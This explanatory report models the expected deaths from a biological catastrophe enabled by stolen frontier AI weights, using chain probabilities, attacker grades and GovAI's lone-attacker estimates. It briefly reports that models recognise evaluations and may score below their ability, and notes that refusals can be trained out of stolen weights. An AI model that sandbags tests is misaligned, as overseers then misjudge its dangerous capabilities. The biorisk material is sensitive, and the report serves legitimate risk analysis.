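# Estimating the expected harm of a biological catastrophe enabled by stolen AI model weights

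## Stolen model weights, biological risk and expected value

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. In a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, they fill terabytes of storage, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the safeguards its developer has put around it. Developers have always guarded weights as trade secrets. They now have a second reason to guard them, because they rate their strongest models as capable of seriously helping people who want to make biological weapons.

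No deaths from biological weapons are on record as a result of somebody stealing such a model, so we can't estimate the expected number by counting past cases. Analysts of rare disasters usually split the disaster into steps, give each step a probability, multiply the probabilities together, and multiply the product by the number of deaths the disaster would cause. We call this kind of estimate a chain model and each of its steps a link.

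### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want a model's weights more than any other part of it. Press and industry estimates put the cost of training at 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including data and engineering. The weights are the product of all that spending. To run the model, someone who has them needs only computing power and a description of the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the computing cost for 2024 models at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. OpenAI's retail price for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is 40 dollars per million output tokens, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*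 (2026). That is four cents per thousand, still trivial compared with the cost of training.

A stolen training method is much less useful to most thieves than stolen weights, which are already a trained model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that only an actor with enough computing power, data and engineers can turn such a method into a model.

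A company can block misuse of its own service because the requests run on systems it controls. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Anthropic could not block a thief's requests this way, because they would run on systems it did not control.

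Two recent releases illustrate how much of a commercial product lies outside the weights. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that filters on Fable block most requests involving biology research, and an older model answers instead. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a product for approved biology laboratories that has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and Rosalind 9.4 percent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Some refusals come from training and so are built into the weights, but anyone who holds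 the weights can remove those refusals with further training.

A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download also gives up control, but it chooses the moment and can prepare for it. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a US government analysis of such open releases, discusses weakening a model's dangerous abilities before publication, but acknowledges that experts know little about how well the various safeguards work. After publication, there is no point in guarding the remaining copies. A theft involves no such preparation, and at first only the thief has the stolen copy. If the thief is a state, it might keep the copy and use it (the state route), either directly or through a proxy, a group outside the government that acts with its support or supplies. On the leak route, the copy spreads to people the thief does not control, and the outcome begins to resemble an unplanned open release.

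In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) express the effect of different forms of access as a multiplier on harm. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a company's service, less than 1 for vetted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. The multiplier for stolen weights would depend on who has them. If one careful holder keeps them, only that actor can use them, though it may be a very capable one. If they leak, they belong in the same category as open weights.

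### Who could steal it

RAND sorts attackers into five grades by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which would probably stop attackers of the same grade. The first grade is an amateur with limited training, a few days and up to 1,000 dollars. The second is a competent professional working alone for several weeks with up to 10,000 dollars. The third is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to 1 million dollars. RAND also puts disloyal employees in this grade, because their far better access makes up for having far less money. The fourth is the routine work of a strong intelligence service: about 100 specialists, a year, up to 10 million dollars, and state powers such as legal cover. The leading nations can each run more than 100 operations of this size in a year. The fifth is the handful of operations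 that the most capable states care about most, with about 1,000 people, several years, up to 1 billion dollars and methods years ahead of public knowledge. Stopping a state therefore requires at least SL4, and SL5 if the state wants the model badly enough. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

To use these levels in a chain model, an estimator has to turn phrases in RAND's definitions, such as "can likely thwart", into probabilities without much guidance. The specialists whom RAND consulted agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but hardly at all about the top of the scale. Some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The estimate also has to account for repeated attempts. For example, if a defence stops 95 percent of attempts (an invented figure), the chance that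 at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 40 percent.

The models themselves may also shift the grades. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If attackers gain such abilities, the sums in RAND's scale will buy more than they did in 2024.

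### How developers grade biological capability

A stolen model affects deaths from biological weapons only to the extent that it adds to what its holder could already do. Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success from using the model, compared with using only the other tools available. Developers set thresholds and announce whether a model has crossed them, but they do not publish uplift as a number.

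Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes, it concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in obtaining and deploying a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and Anthropic reworded it in 2026. The older text concerned helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3 of the company's policy, a model crosses the threshold only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

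Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it matters a good deal for estimating the harm from theft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but holds that they do not meet the new wording. A model can therefore fall below CB-2 and still be useful to a skilled state team, which has its own specialists and may only want them to work faster.

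The same third-party notes record that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 in April 2026. *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*, from gentic.news, reports that Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and applied protective measures for both anyway. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not meet CB-2 either. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, notes that it relied heavily on labour-intensive evaluations, and that the newest automated CB-2 test known to the reviewers dated from May. The gentic.news article raises the concern that slow and incomplete measurement biases the verdict towards "not crossed", and suggests that intermediate warning levels would correct for this. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic again kept the biology filters on the general version, though it reported about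 40 percent fewer biology blocks than with the previous version.

OpenAI's framework, as written in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. High means a model could meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical threats. Critical means a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in this field in July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. In November 2026 it also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol High rather than Critical. The blogger thezvi quotes that finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and notes that scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the models deserve the Critical label, but says he is not so confident that they don't.

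SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, independently tested Astra before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, describes a model that remained highly capable, with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct step up in biological capability. SecureBio also had access to a version without biological safeguards, which is close to what a thief would end up with. This version is the relevant one here because refusals hide part of what a model knows. On OpenAI's knowledge test, GPT-6 Astra answered 63.3 percent of questions correctly and GPT-Rosalind-6, which has identical weights, answered 78.3 percent. When OpenAI counted Rosalind's refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 85.0 percent, above the 80 percent that the company takes as a sign of High capability. The 85.0 percent figure is an upper estimate, since the model would surely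 have got some of the refused questions wrong.

All such scores have become harder to trust. OpenAI found more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor that the model recognises when it is being evaluated, and Anthropic reported the same tendency in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A model that behaves differently in a test can score below its real ability. Even a perfect score would measure only knowledge and reasoning, and only trials with human participants can show how far these carry over to a laboratory.

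### Probability and expected value

A chain model multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps. Suppose someone leaves a locked bicycle worth 600 dollars at a railway station every day. In this invented example, there is a 10 percent probability that a thief will try the lock in a given year, and a 50 percent probability that the lock will give way if a thief tries it. The 50 percent is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Multiplying the two gives a 5 percent probability of losing the bicycle in a year.

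The expected loss is the sum of all the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Here that is 5 percent of 600 dollars plus 95 percent of nothing, or 30 dollars a year. This is an average over many years. In most years the owner loses nothing, and in a bad one she loses 600 dollars. A better lock that gives way in a tenth of attempts would cut the expected loss to 6 dollars a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than 24 dollars a year.

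The probability of each step after the theft is conditional on it, so it has to be estimated for an actor able to steal the weights of a leading AI model. Such an actor probably has more money, more scientists and more patience than most people who might want a biological weapon.

For biological weapons, expected harm is the same sum with deaths in place of dollars, expressed as an average per year. Rare but very large outcomes can make up most of it. An event that kills a million people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year (invented figures again) adds 100 deaths a year to the average, although in almost every year nobody dies. The harm added by a theft is the expected harm with the stolen model minus the expected harm without it. Some people would attempt biological attacks even without the theft, so both expected harms include their victims.

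### The decision and the five links

A developer or a government must decide how much to spend on protection that would stop a state from stealing the weights. Besides requiring money, such protection slows research. RAND's plan for SL5 involves keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers, sharply restricting who can reach them and rethinking how companies build data centres. RAND expects that a company would need help from national security agencies, and that some of the work would take years. HuffPost Greece, in *Anthropic*, reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the protection of weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution and said that no security incident had prompted it.

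The benefit to weigh against these costs is the reduction in the probability of theft multiplied by the added harm a theft would cause. Comparing the two requires putting a money value on each death avoided, as the US Department of Transportation does when it evaluates road-safety measures. An estimate of biological harm alone understates the value of protecting the weights, because thieves could also use a stolen model for cyberattacks, and the theft could wipe out a company's commercial lead.

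For a theft, the chain has five links:

1. **Theft.** An actor copies the weights.
2. **Intent.** The thief, or someone the copy reaches, wants to make a biological weapon or help others to make one.
3. **Added capability.** The model gives that actor something that other tools and experts would not have given.
4. **Production.** The actor succeeds in making the weapon.
5. **Release.** Somebody uses it, or it escapes.

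The estimator's last step is to multiply by the number of deaths that follow a release. Added capability is an odd item on the list because it is a comparison between two scenarios, not an event that happens or doesn't.

No known published model covers all five links for the case of theft. Anterola and colleagues use a method that comes close. They multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, and break the probability of success into conditional steps. They produced figures for cyberattacks this way, using assumptions they present as illustrative. For biology, they judged the evidence too thin to support a number and used the method to identify which evidence was missing.

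Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, are more doubtful about the whole approach. They observe that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to produce a very broad range, when a regulator wants a specific threshold. A chain model for stolen weights would have the same problems. This is a stronger objection to using such estimates to set a legal limit than to using them to plan spending. If the whole range lies above or below the cost of protection, its width does not affect the spending decision. If the cost lies inside the range, the estimate cannot settle the decision.

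## The chain written as a formula, with a worked example

An estimator who writes the chain down as a formula can change one number while the others stay fixed. Six symbols are enough:

- *t* is the number of thefts expected in a year. For a rare event this is almost the same as the probability of one theft in a year.
- *i* is the probability that, after a theft, an actor with access to the model sets out to make a biological weapon.
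- *s* is the probability that this actor succeeds in making it.
- *r* is the probability that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape.
- *e* is the probability of take-off, meaning that the released pathogen spreads into an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, draws the line at 10,000 deaths.
- *d* is the average number of deaths once an epidemic has taken off.

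The expected deaths from one theft are *i* × *s* × *r* × *e* × *d*, and multiplying by *t* gives deaths per year. The formula splits the expected deaths from a release into *e* and *d* because published figures exist for each. It ignores deaths from releases that don't take off, which has little effect on the estimate. With Righetti's figures of a 20 percent chance of take-off and 2.5 million deaths after it, a release causes 500,000 deaths on average, and failed releases could add at most 8,000.

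Added capability is the difference between the value of *s* with the model and the value without it, so it has no symbol of its own.

### Why the multiplication is exact

A common objection to chain models is that the steps depend on one another, so nobody should multiply their probabilities. This is true of unconditional probabilities but not of conditional ones. Imagine 1,000 thefts (an invented number, like the others in this paragraph). After 100 of them somebody tries to make a weapon, 30 of those attempts succeed, and somebody releases 6 of the 30 weapons. The three conditional probabilities are 100/1,000, 30/100 and 6/30. When we multiply them, the 100s and the 30s cancel and leave 6/1,000, which is exactly the share of thefts that ended in a release. The general form is the chain rule of probability:

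P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule holds however strongly the steps depend on one another, as Anterola and colleagues point out about their own similar product formula. Errors come from the numbers, because an estimator rarely has the right conditional probability and uses something similar instead.

As an invented example, suppose that half of all teams are skilled and half are unskilled, and that making a weapon takes two steps. A skilled team has a 90 percent chance of passing each step, and an unskilled team has a 10 percent chance. The average chance across all teams is 50 percent at each step, but nine in ten of the teams that pass the first step are skilled, so the chance of passing the second step, given the first, is 82 percent. The chance of passing both is therefore 0.5 × 0.82, or 41 percent. Multiplying the two averages would give 25 percent,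 which is too low. Anterola and colleagues account for this in their analysis of biology by giving each class of actor its own probabilities, but they acknowledge neglecting the correlation between stages in their analysis of cyberattacks.

The choice of steps is another source of error. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) recommend leaving out any step that would help the attacker but isn't necessary, and any step whose obstacle an earlier step already covers. Each step multiplies the result by a number below 1, so a needless step with a probability of 0.5 halves the estimate. Leaving out a necessary step makes the estimate too high. In a chain for stolen weights, the risk of double counting is greatest between added capability and production. An estimator counts the same obstacle twice by multiplying by the probability that the model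 helps, and then by a low probability of success for a team that lacks the skills the model would supply.

How finely to divide the steps is a matter of judgement. Murray and colleagues find narrow steps easier for an expert to judge and easier to match with a test of an AI model. But an expert who answers a broad question ("would this group succeed?") can allow for ways of succeeding that nobody has listed, which are lost when the question is split up. Experts who answer narrow questions may also picture different ways of carrying out each step, so the product of their answers doesn't describe any one scenario.

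### Added harm as a difference of two products

To find the added harm, the estimator works out the product twice, once for the world with the stolen model (subscript 1) and once for the world without it (subscript 0), and subtracts:

Added harm per year = *t* × (*i*₁*s*₁*r*₁*e*₁*d*₁ − *i*₀*s*₀*r*₀*e*₀*d*₀)

If the model changes only the probability of success, the other factors are the same in both products and the formula shortens to *t* × *i* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × *r* × *e* × *d*. But a model that makes a weapon easier to build may also make more people want to try. In that case the short form doesn't apply, and multiplying the increase in intent by the increase in success also gives the wrong answer.

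Take 1,000 actors who might get hold of a stolen model, again with invented numbers. Without the model, 10 of them try to make a weapon and 1 succeeds. With it, 20 try and 6 succeed. The theft has added 5 successes per 1,000 actors. Intent has risen by 0.01 and the success rate by 0.20, and the product of these increases is 0.002, or only 2 successes per 1,000. The missing 3 have two causes. The 10 who would have tried anyway now succeed three times instead of once, which adds 2. The 10 newcomers would have had one success among them even at the old rate, which adds 1. In symbols:

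*i*₁*s*₁ − *i*₀*s*₀ = *i*₀(*s*₁ − *s*₀) + (*i*₁ − *i*₀)*s*₀ + (*i*₁ − *i*₀)(*s*₁ − *s*₀)

The product of the differences is only the last of the three terms. The first term matters most for an actor that already has a weapons programme, and the second for a capable actor that had no interest in one until the model became available.

Anterola and colleagues use the same subtraction for cyberattacks. In their calculation, AI raises the number of attempts and, for the three least capable of the five grades of attacker, the success rate. The harm per successful attack stays fixed. Murray and colleagues mention that more people may try when success becomes more likely, but they do not model this effect.

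Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, estimates how many expected deaths from biological attacks a chatbot adds. He used an OpenAI experiment in which 100 participants wrote answers to five planning tasks, half with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone. Experts scored the answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy. Walsh treated the scores as stand-ins for the probability of success at each of five steps, multiplied these probabilities together in 10,000 simulated runs, and assumed a successful attack would kill 100,000 people with or without the chatbot. He got 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, a difference of 1,200.

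Walsh calls the scenario notional, and the figures need a good deal of caution. A score of 5 out of 10 for a written plan is not a 50 percent chance of carrying it out, and OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Still, the example shows how small changes at each step multiply into a large change in the result. If all five steps were equally hard, increasing the probability of success at each from about 0.35 to about 0.44 would raise expected deaths from 500 to 1,700.

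He also warns that the number of deaths depends on the earlier steps. A more dangerous pathogen may be harder to obtain, which lowers the probability of success, and an unusually severe disease may bring a faster public-health response, which lowers the number of deaths. Multiplying the success rate for an easy weapon by the deaths from a difficult one therefore estimates the harm from an attack that nobody is likely to carry out.

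### Steps with more than one route

Every step in the chain so far must succeed, and no probability is greater than 1, so the product of the probabilities can never exceed the smallest one. If a production step has a 2 percent chance of success (an invented figure), even perfect help with all the other steps cannot lift the total above 2 percent. Anterola and colleagues rely on this when they argue that help with information alone may change little as long as the physical and hands-on stages remain hard, though they expect automation to wear those barriers down.

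Some steps have alternatives, and for these the multiplication is wrong. Say that a thief who wants the bicycle at the railway station can cut the lock, with a 50 percent chance, or unbolt the rack, with a 20 percent chance (both invented). He fails only if both methods fail. For two independent routes with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

which here is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60 percent. Adding the two chances would give 70 percent, because it counts twice the 10 percent of cases in which both methods would have worked. The 40 percent chance that one of ten thefts of weights gets through a defence that stops 95 percent of them comes from the same formula, with ten routes instead of two.

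Unlike the chain rule, this calculation requires the two methods to succeed or fail independently. If both depend on whether the thief owns good tools, a thief who fails with the lock will probably fail with the rack too, and the combined chance falls back towards 50 percent. Murray and colleagues also describe a third case, in which choosing one route rules out the others. If the thief has time for only one attempt, his chance of success is that of the method he picks.

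Anterola and colleagues think that two of their six stages, acquisition and delivery, have alternative routes. An estimator who gives such a stage the small probability of a single route will underestimate the probability of the whole chain. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled whether the routes can replace one another, and that the answer may differ between a lone individual and a state. A state with many laboratories can pursue several routes at once, while an individual with little money may have to choose one.

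The inputs to these formulas have to come from elsewhere, and Anterola and colleagues give no casualty figure for biology. They point out that an estimator can check a guess about cybersecurity harm against breach reports and victim surveys, but has practically no modern record of sophisticated biological attacks to check against.

### Where the numbers come from

The most fully described procedure for filling in such a chain has six steps. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI developed it on cyberattacks and intend it for biological weapons too.

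1. **Choose the scenarios.** The estimator lists kinds of attacker, target and method, and picks combinations that represent the rest. In cybersecurity the lists gave 560 combinations, which the team cut down by looking at past attacks, at plausibility and at where AI was likely to help most.
2. **Build the model.** Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step and the damage per success.
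3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** This relies on historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. As a check on the review, the team changed three of the twelve probabilities that one expert had to assess, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three.
4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** These are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. A useful one must still separate strong models from weak ones, have the confidence of other researchers and resemble the step it stands for.
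5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts consider an imaginary model that can solve a given benchmark task and everything easier but mostly fails on anything harder. They estimate what each factor in the chain would be if an attacker had that model, and repeat this for about five levels of difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws a value for every factor from the range the experts gave, multiplies the chain through, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of annual harm.

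Murray and colleagues designed the fifth step to limit overconfidence. Each expert estimates alone, the group discusses the answers, and everyone may then revise their own. An estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two values. One scenario can take a qualified person up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the field in question. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated a single scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at larger scale. The simulated experts' estimates agreed closely with those of only one of the two human groups the team compared them with, so the result is encouraging but limited.

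The indicators can also become less useful as models improve. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, names Cybench as one of the two main benchmarks in the cyber study. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had excluded it because the best models scored about 93 percent and the test could no longer distinguish between them.

For a theft of weights, step three would be the first serious obstacle. The estimator needs the probability that a particular state would make and release a biological weapon without the model, and no usable frequencies exist for that. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper bound. The bound is loose for an event that one might expect once in several centuries.

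The sixth step probably understates the total harm when a few enormous events account for most of it, because the ranges reflect how unsure the experts are about an average, not how much individual events differ. This weakness matters more for epidemics than for most cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the enormous events separately. A related mistake is to put the middle value of each range into the formula, when an expected value requires the average. If 100,000, 1 million and 10 million deaths are equally likely (invented figures), the middle value is 1 million and the average is 3.7 million.

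### A worked example

The example below uses a single number for each of its nine inputs and leaves out the last three of the six steps. Four inputs come from published work. The other five are illustrative values chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and no evidence supports them over values several times higher or lower.

| Route | Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Thefts per year | 0.10 | Illustrative |
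| State | Intent to make a weapon | 0.02 | Illustrative |
| State | Added probability of success | 0.05 | Illustrative |
| State | Release | 0.10 | Illustrative |
| State | Take-off | 0.20 | Published |
| State | Deaths after take-off | 2.5 million | Published |
| Leak | Copy spreads beyond the thief's control | 0.10 | Illustrative |
| Leak | Window | One third of a year | Published |
| Leak | Added deaths per year while the copy circulates | 12,000 | Published |

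On the state route, the expected added deaths per theft are

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 2,500,000 = 50

This is equivalent to a one in 50,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. The last two inputs are Righetti's central estimates for attacks by individuals and very small groups. He left out states, so applying the figures to a state is a stretch. A government might choose a weapon that doesn't spread from person to person, to protect its own population, or it might have the expertise to make one that spreads better than one an individual could make.

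The 0.05 is a difference between two success rates, so this calculation uses the short form of the added-harm formula, which assumes that the theft leaves the state's intent unchanged. If the model instead raised intent from 0.01 to 0.02 and success from 0.40 to 0.45 (also illustrative), the product of intent and success would be 0.009 with the model and 0.004 without it. The difference would be 0.005 instead of 0.001, and the state route would come to 250 deaths. Both versions use the same intent with the model and the same gain in success. The extra 200 deaths come from the added chance that a state that could probably have made a weapon anyway decides to try because of the model.

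On the leak route, they are

0.10 × 1/3 × 12,000 = 400

The 12,000 is the difference between Righetti's central estimates of annual deaths from lone attackers with and without highly capable AI help. It already covers intent, success, release, take-off and deaths, so these don't appear as separate factors. His estimate assumes no further safeguards, which fits a stolen copy better than a company's own service. It also assumes that the AI reaches specific levels of ability and that would-be attackers can use it. A leaked model that needs expensive hardware might meet the first condition but not the second.

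The third of a year is the window between the theft and someone else's open release of an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Once an equal model is free to download, the deaths it leads to would have happened without the theft, so they no longer count as added. Multiplying by a third assumes that harm builds up evenly from the day of the leak. But someone who starts work during the window may finish after it closes, and anyone who needs longer than four months would have had the open model in time to use it even without the theft.

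The two routes together come to 450 deaths per theft. Simple addition is correct here even though the routes aren't mutually exclusive, because expected deaths add up in a way that probabilities don't. A state can use the model and also let it leak, and the total is still right as long as neither figure includes deaths that belong to the other. With 0.10 thefts a year, the result is

0.10 × (50 + 400) = 45 deaths per year

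Eight ninths of this comes from the leak route, but the example gives no reason to think that leaks are more dangerous than states. The gap comes from the inputs. The state route multiplies three small invented probabilities, whose product is one in 10,000 before any published figure is included, while the leak route has only one. The leak route's 12,000 deaths are also a total over more than 200 million people who might in principle attempt an attack, while the state route covers a single actor. Raising the state's intent from 0.02 to 0.20 would reverse the order.

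Righetti equates his 12,000 deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. At that rate, preventing 45 deaths a year would justify spending up to about $375 million a year on protection that was certain to prevent the theft. That sum is unsuitable for setting a company's budget, because the 45 deaths were calculated from five invented numbers, and the ranges around Righetti's own estimates of deaths span a factor of 100 or more.

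## The most detailed published estimate: GovAI's lone-attacker model

The estimate of 12,000 deaths a year on the leak route comes from the most detailed published attempt to turn an AI model's test results into a number of deaths. Righetti modeled what would follow if a company found that its model helped novices in a laboratory, using a chain of six factors, each with its own evidence and range. The chain doesn't include theft, but it covers the steps that would come after a theft and shows how much evidence there is for each.

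### Who and what it covers

Righetti defines a lone attacker as an individual or group of up to five people who want to cause harm and take no direction from a terrorist organisation or government. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, fits this definition. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological agents before turning to sarin gas, is excluded because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Righetti's 10,000-death threshold for an epidemic counts excess deaths from a transmissible disease within three years. The 2009 swine flu would meet it, but the anthrax letters, which killed five people, would not.

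Righetti chose this narrow scope for two reasons. Few other weapons within an individual's reach could kill on this scale, and biological attacks killed only nine people between 1970 and 2019. Lone attackers are also among the people least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to change their chances. The estimate excludes larger groups, governments and biological agents that do not spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests reading it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from a model of the same ability.

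### The six factors

The estimate is a single product:

deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × intent × take-off × deaths after take-off

The people and intent factors together replace *i* in the general formula, and the two success rates replace *s* and most of *r*, because operational success includes releasing the pathogen. The last two factors are *e* and *d*.

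Righetti divides the world's potential attackers into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else of working age who could pay for the equipment. The table gives his central values. The value after an arrow applies once AI is good enough to help novices.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
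|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Take-off | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths after take-off | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

**People with the means.** Righetti rates the evidence as high for this factor and one other. He started from American degree statistics, which record about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates and 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year. He multiplied these by the number of graduating classes still of working age, discounting older classes because they were smaller and learned techniques that have since changed. For the biologists, the discount reduces 45 classes to the equivalent of 16. He kept only people who could spend between $10,000 and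 $100,000 on equipment, and multiplied by about 3.5 to extend the estimate from the United States to the world. This gives roughly 100,000 biologists, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. He thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 40,000 and 400,000.

**Laboratory success** is the chance of making a known virus in a working laboratory with nobody trying to stop the attempt. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could manage with online resources.

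The chance of success depends heavily on how long people keep trying. From terrorism case studies, data on how attackers prepared and a survey, Righetti concluded that about half of those still trying give up with each doubling of the time required. Of the people who put in one month, about a third would continue for three months, a sixth for six and a twelfth for a year. He checked this against how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions, which he admits are distant comparisons. The survey, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), covered 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Their combined answers on persistence and success imply that about 11 percent of biologists and 1 percent of STEM graduates would succeed. An earlier assessment by 12 experts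 had put the chance at 55 to 75 percent for highly skilled individuals and 0 to 5 percent for novices. Righetti settled on 20 percent for biologists, with a range of 5 to 50 percent, and 1 percent for STEM graduates, with a range of 0.1 to 4 percent.

According to the survey's figures, 85 percent of the STEM graduates' successes come from people who spend at least six months on the work. An AI model would therefore add the most successes by helping the majority, who give up sooner, to succeed before they quit.

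**Operational success.** A person who can make a virus in a proper laboratory might still fail outside one because they lack materials, a workable site, secrecy or a way to release it. To estimate the chance of success, Righetti looked at comparable undertakings. In a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents got them. He used high-value heists, 18 of 23 of which succeeded, as an upper bound. He estimated about 20 percent for an average novice, then raised the figure because the few novices who pass the laboratory stage are probably unusually able and determined. The chain rule requires this correction whenever one skill helps at two steps.

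His summary table labels this row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the numbers are the share who succeed. In a more detailed table, 33,000 biologists succeed in the laboratory and 22,000 of them, about two thirds, also succeed operationally. By coincidence, a reader who trusts the label gets almost the same total risk, but attributes too little of it to biologists. They account for about 70 percent of expected attacks today if 67 percent is their success rate, but only about 36 percent if it is their failure rate. The values also vary within the report. The detailed table has 65 and 26 percent, and the accompanying text gives 50 percent for the relevant novices.

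**Take-off.** Righetti rates the evidence for this step as low and publishes less of it because the details are sensitive. He multiplies a 40 percent chance that any known design could cause an epidemic by a 50 percent chance that the attacker picks such a design and an 80 percent chance that it then spreads. This gives 16 percent, which he rounds to 20, with a range of 10 to 40. He gave the survey little weight because its respondents split into two groups over whether a suitable design exists.

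**Deaths after take-off.** No one has deliberately started an epidemic of this kind, so he used natural epidemics, which he considers a good substitute. He reasons that an attacker might choose the easiest pathogen to make over the deadliest, but that someone trying to cause harm is also less likely to cause the mildest outcomes. Most of the averages he derived from historical data and forecasts lie between 1 and 4.5 million deaths. They fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million when he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. His estimate of 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, therefore depends heavily on the probability of an epidemic far worse than Covid-19.

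### What the chain gives

Righetti compares three situations. The baseline has no AI help beyond what existed in about 2023. In the second, an AI model has passed two tests. In the first test, a laboratory trial, the share of STEM graduates who make a virus within three months is 10 percentage points higher with the model than in a control group. In the second test, novices with the model write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in an earlier study. In the third situation, the model also helps identify a more dangerous virus, which raises the chance of take-off to 30 percent and average deaths to 10 million.

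The table sets the results of Righetti's 100,000 simulated runs beside the median answers of six outside experts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| | Baseline | Laboratory and planning help | Help with finding a virus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 1.3% (0.17–15%) |
| Epidemic per year, experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.8% (0.09–7.2%) |
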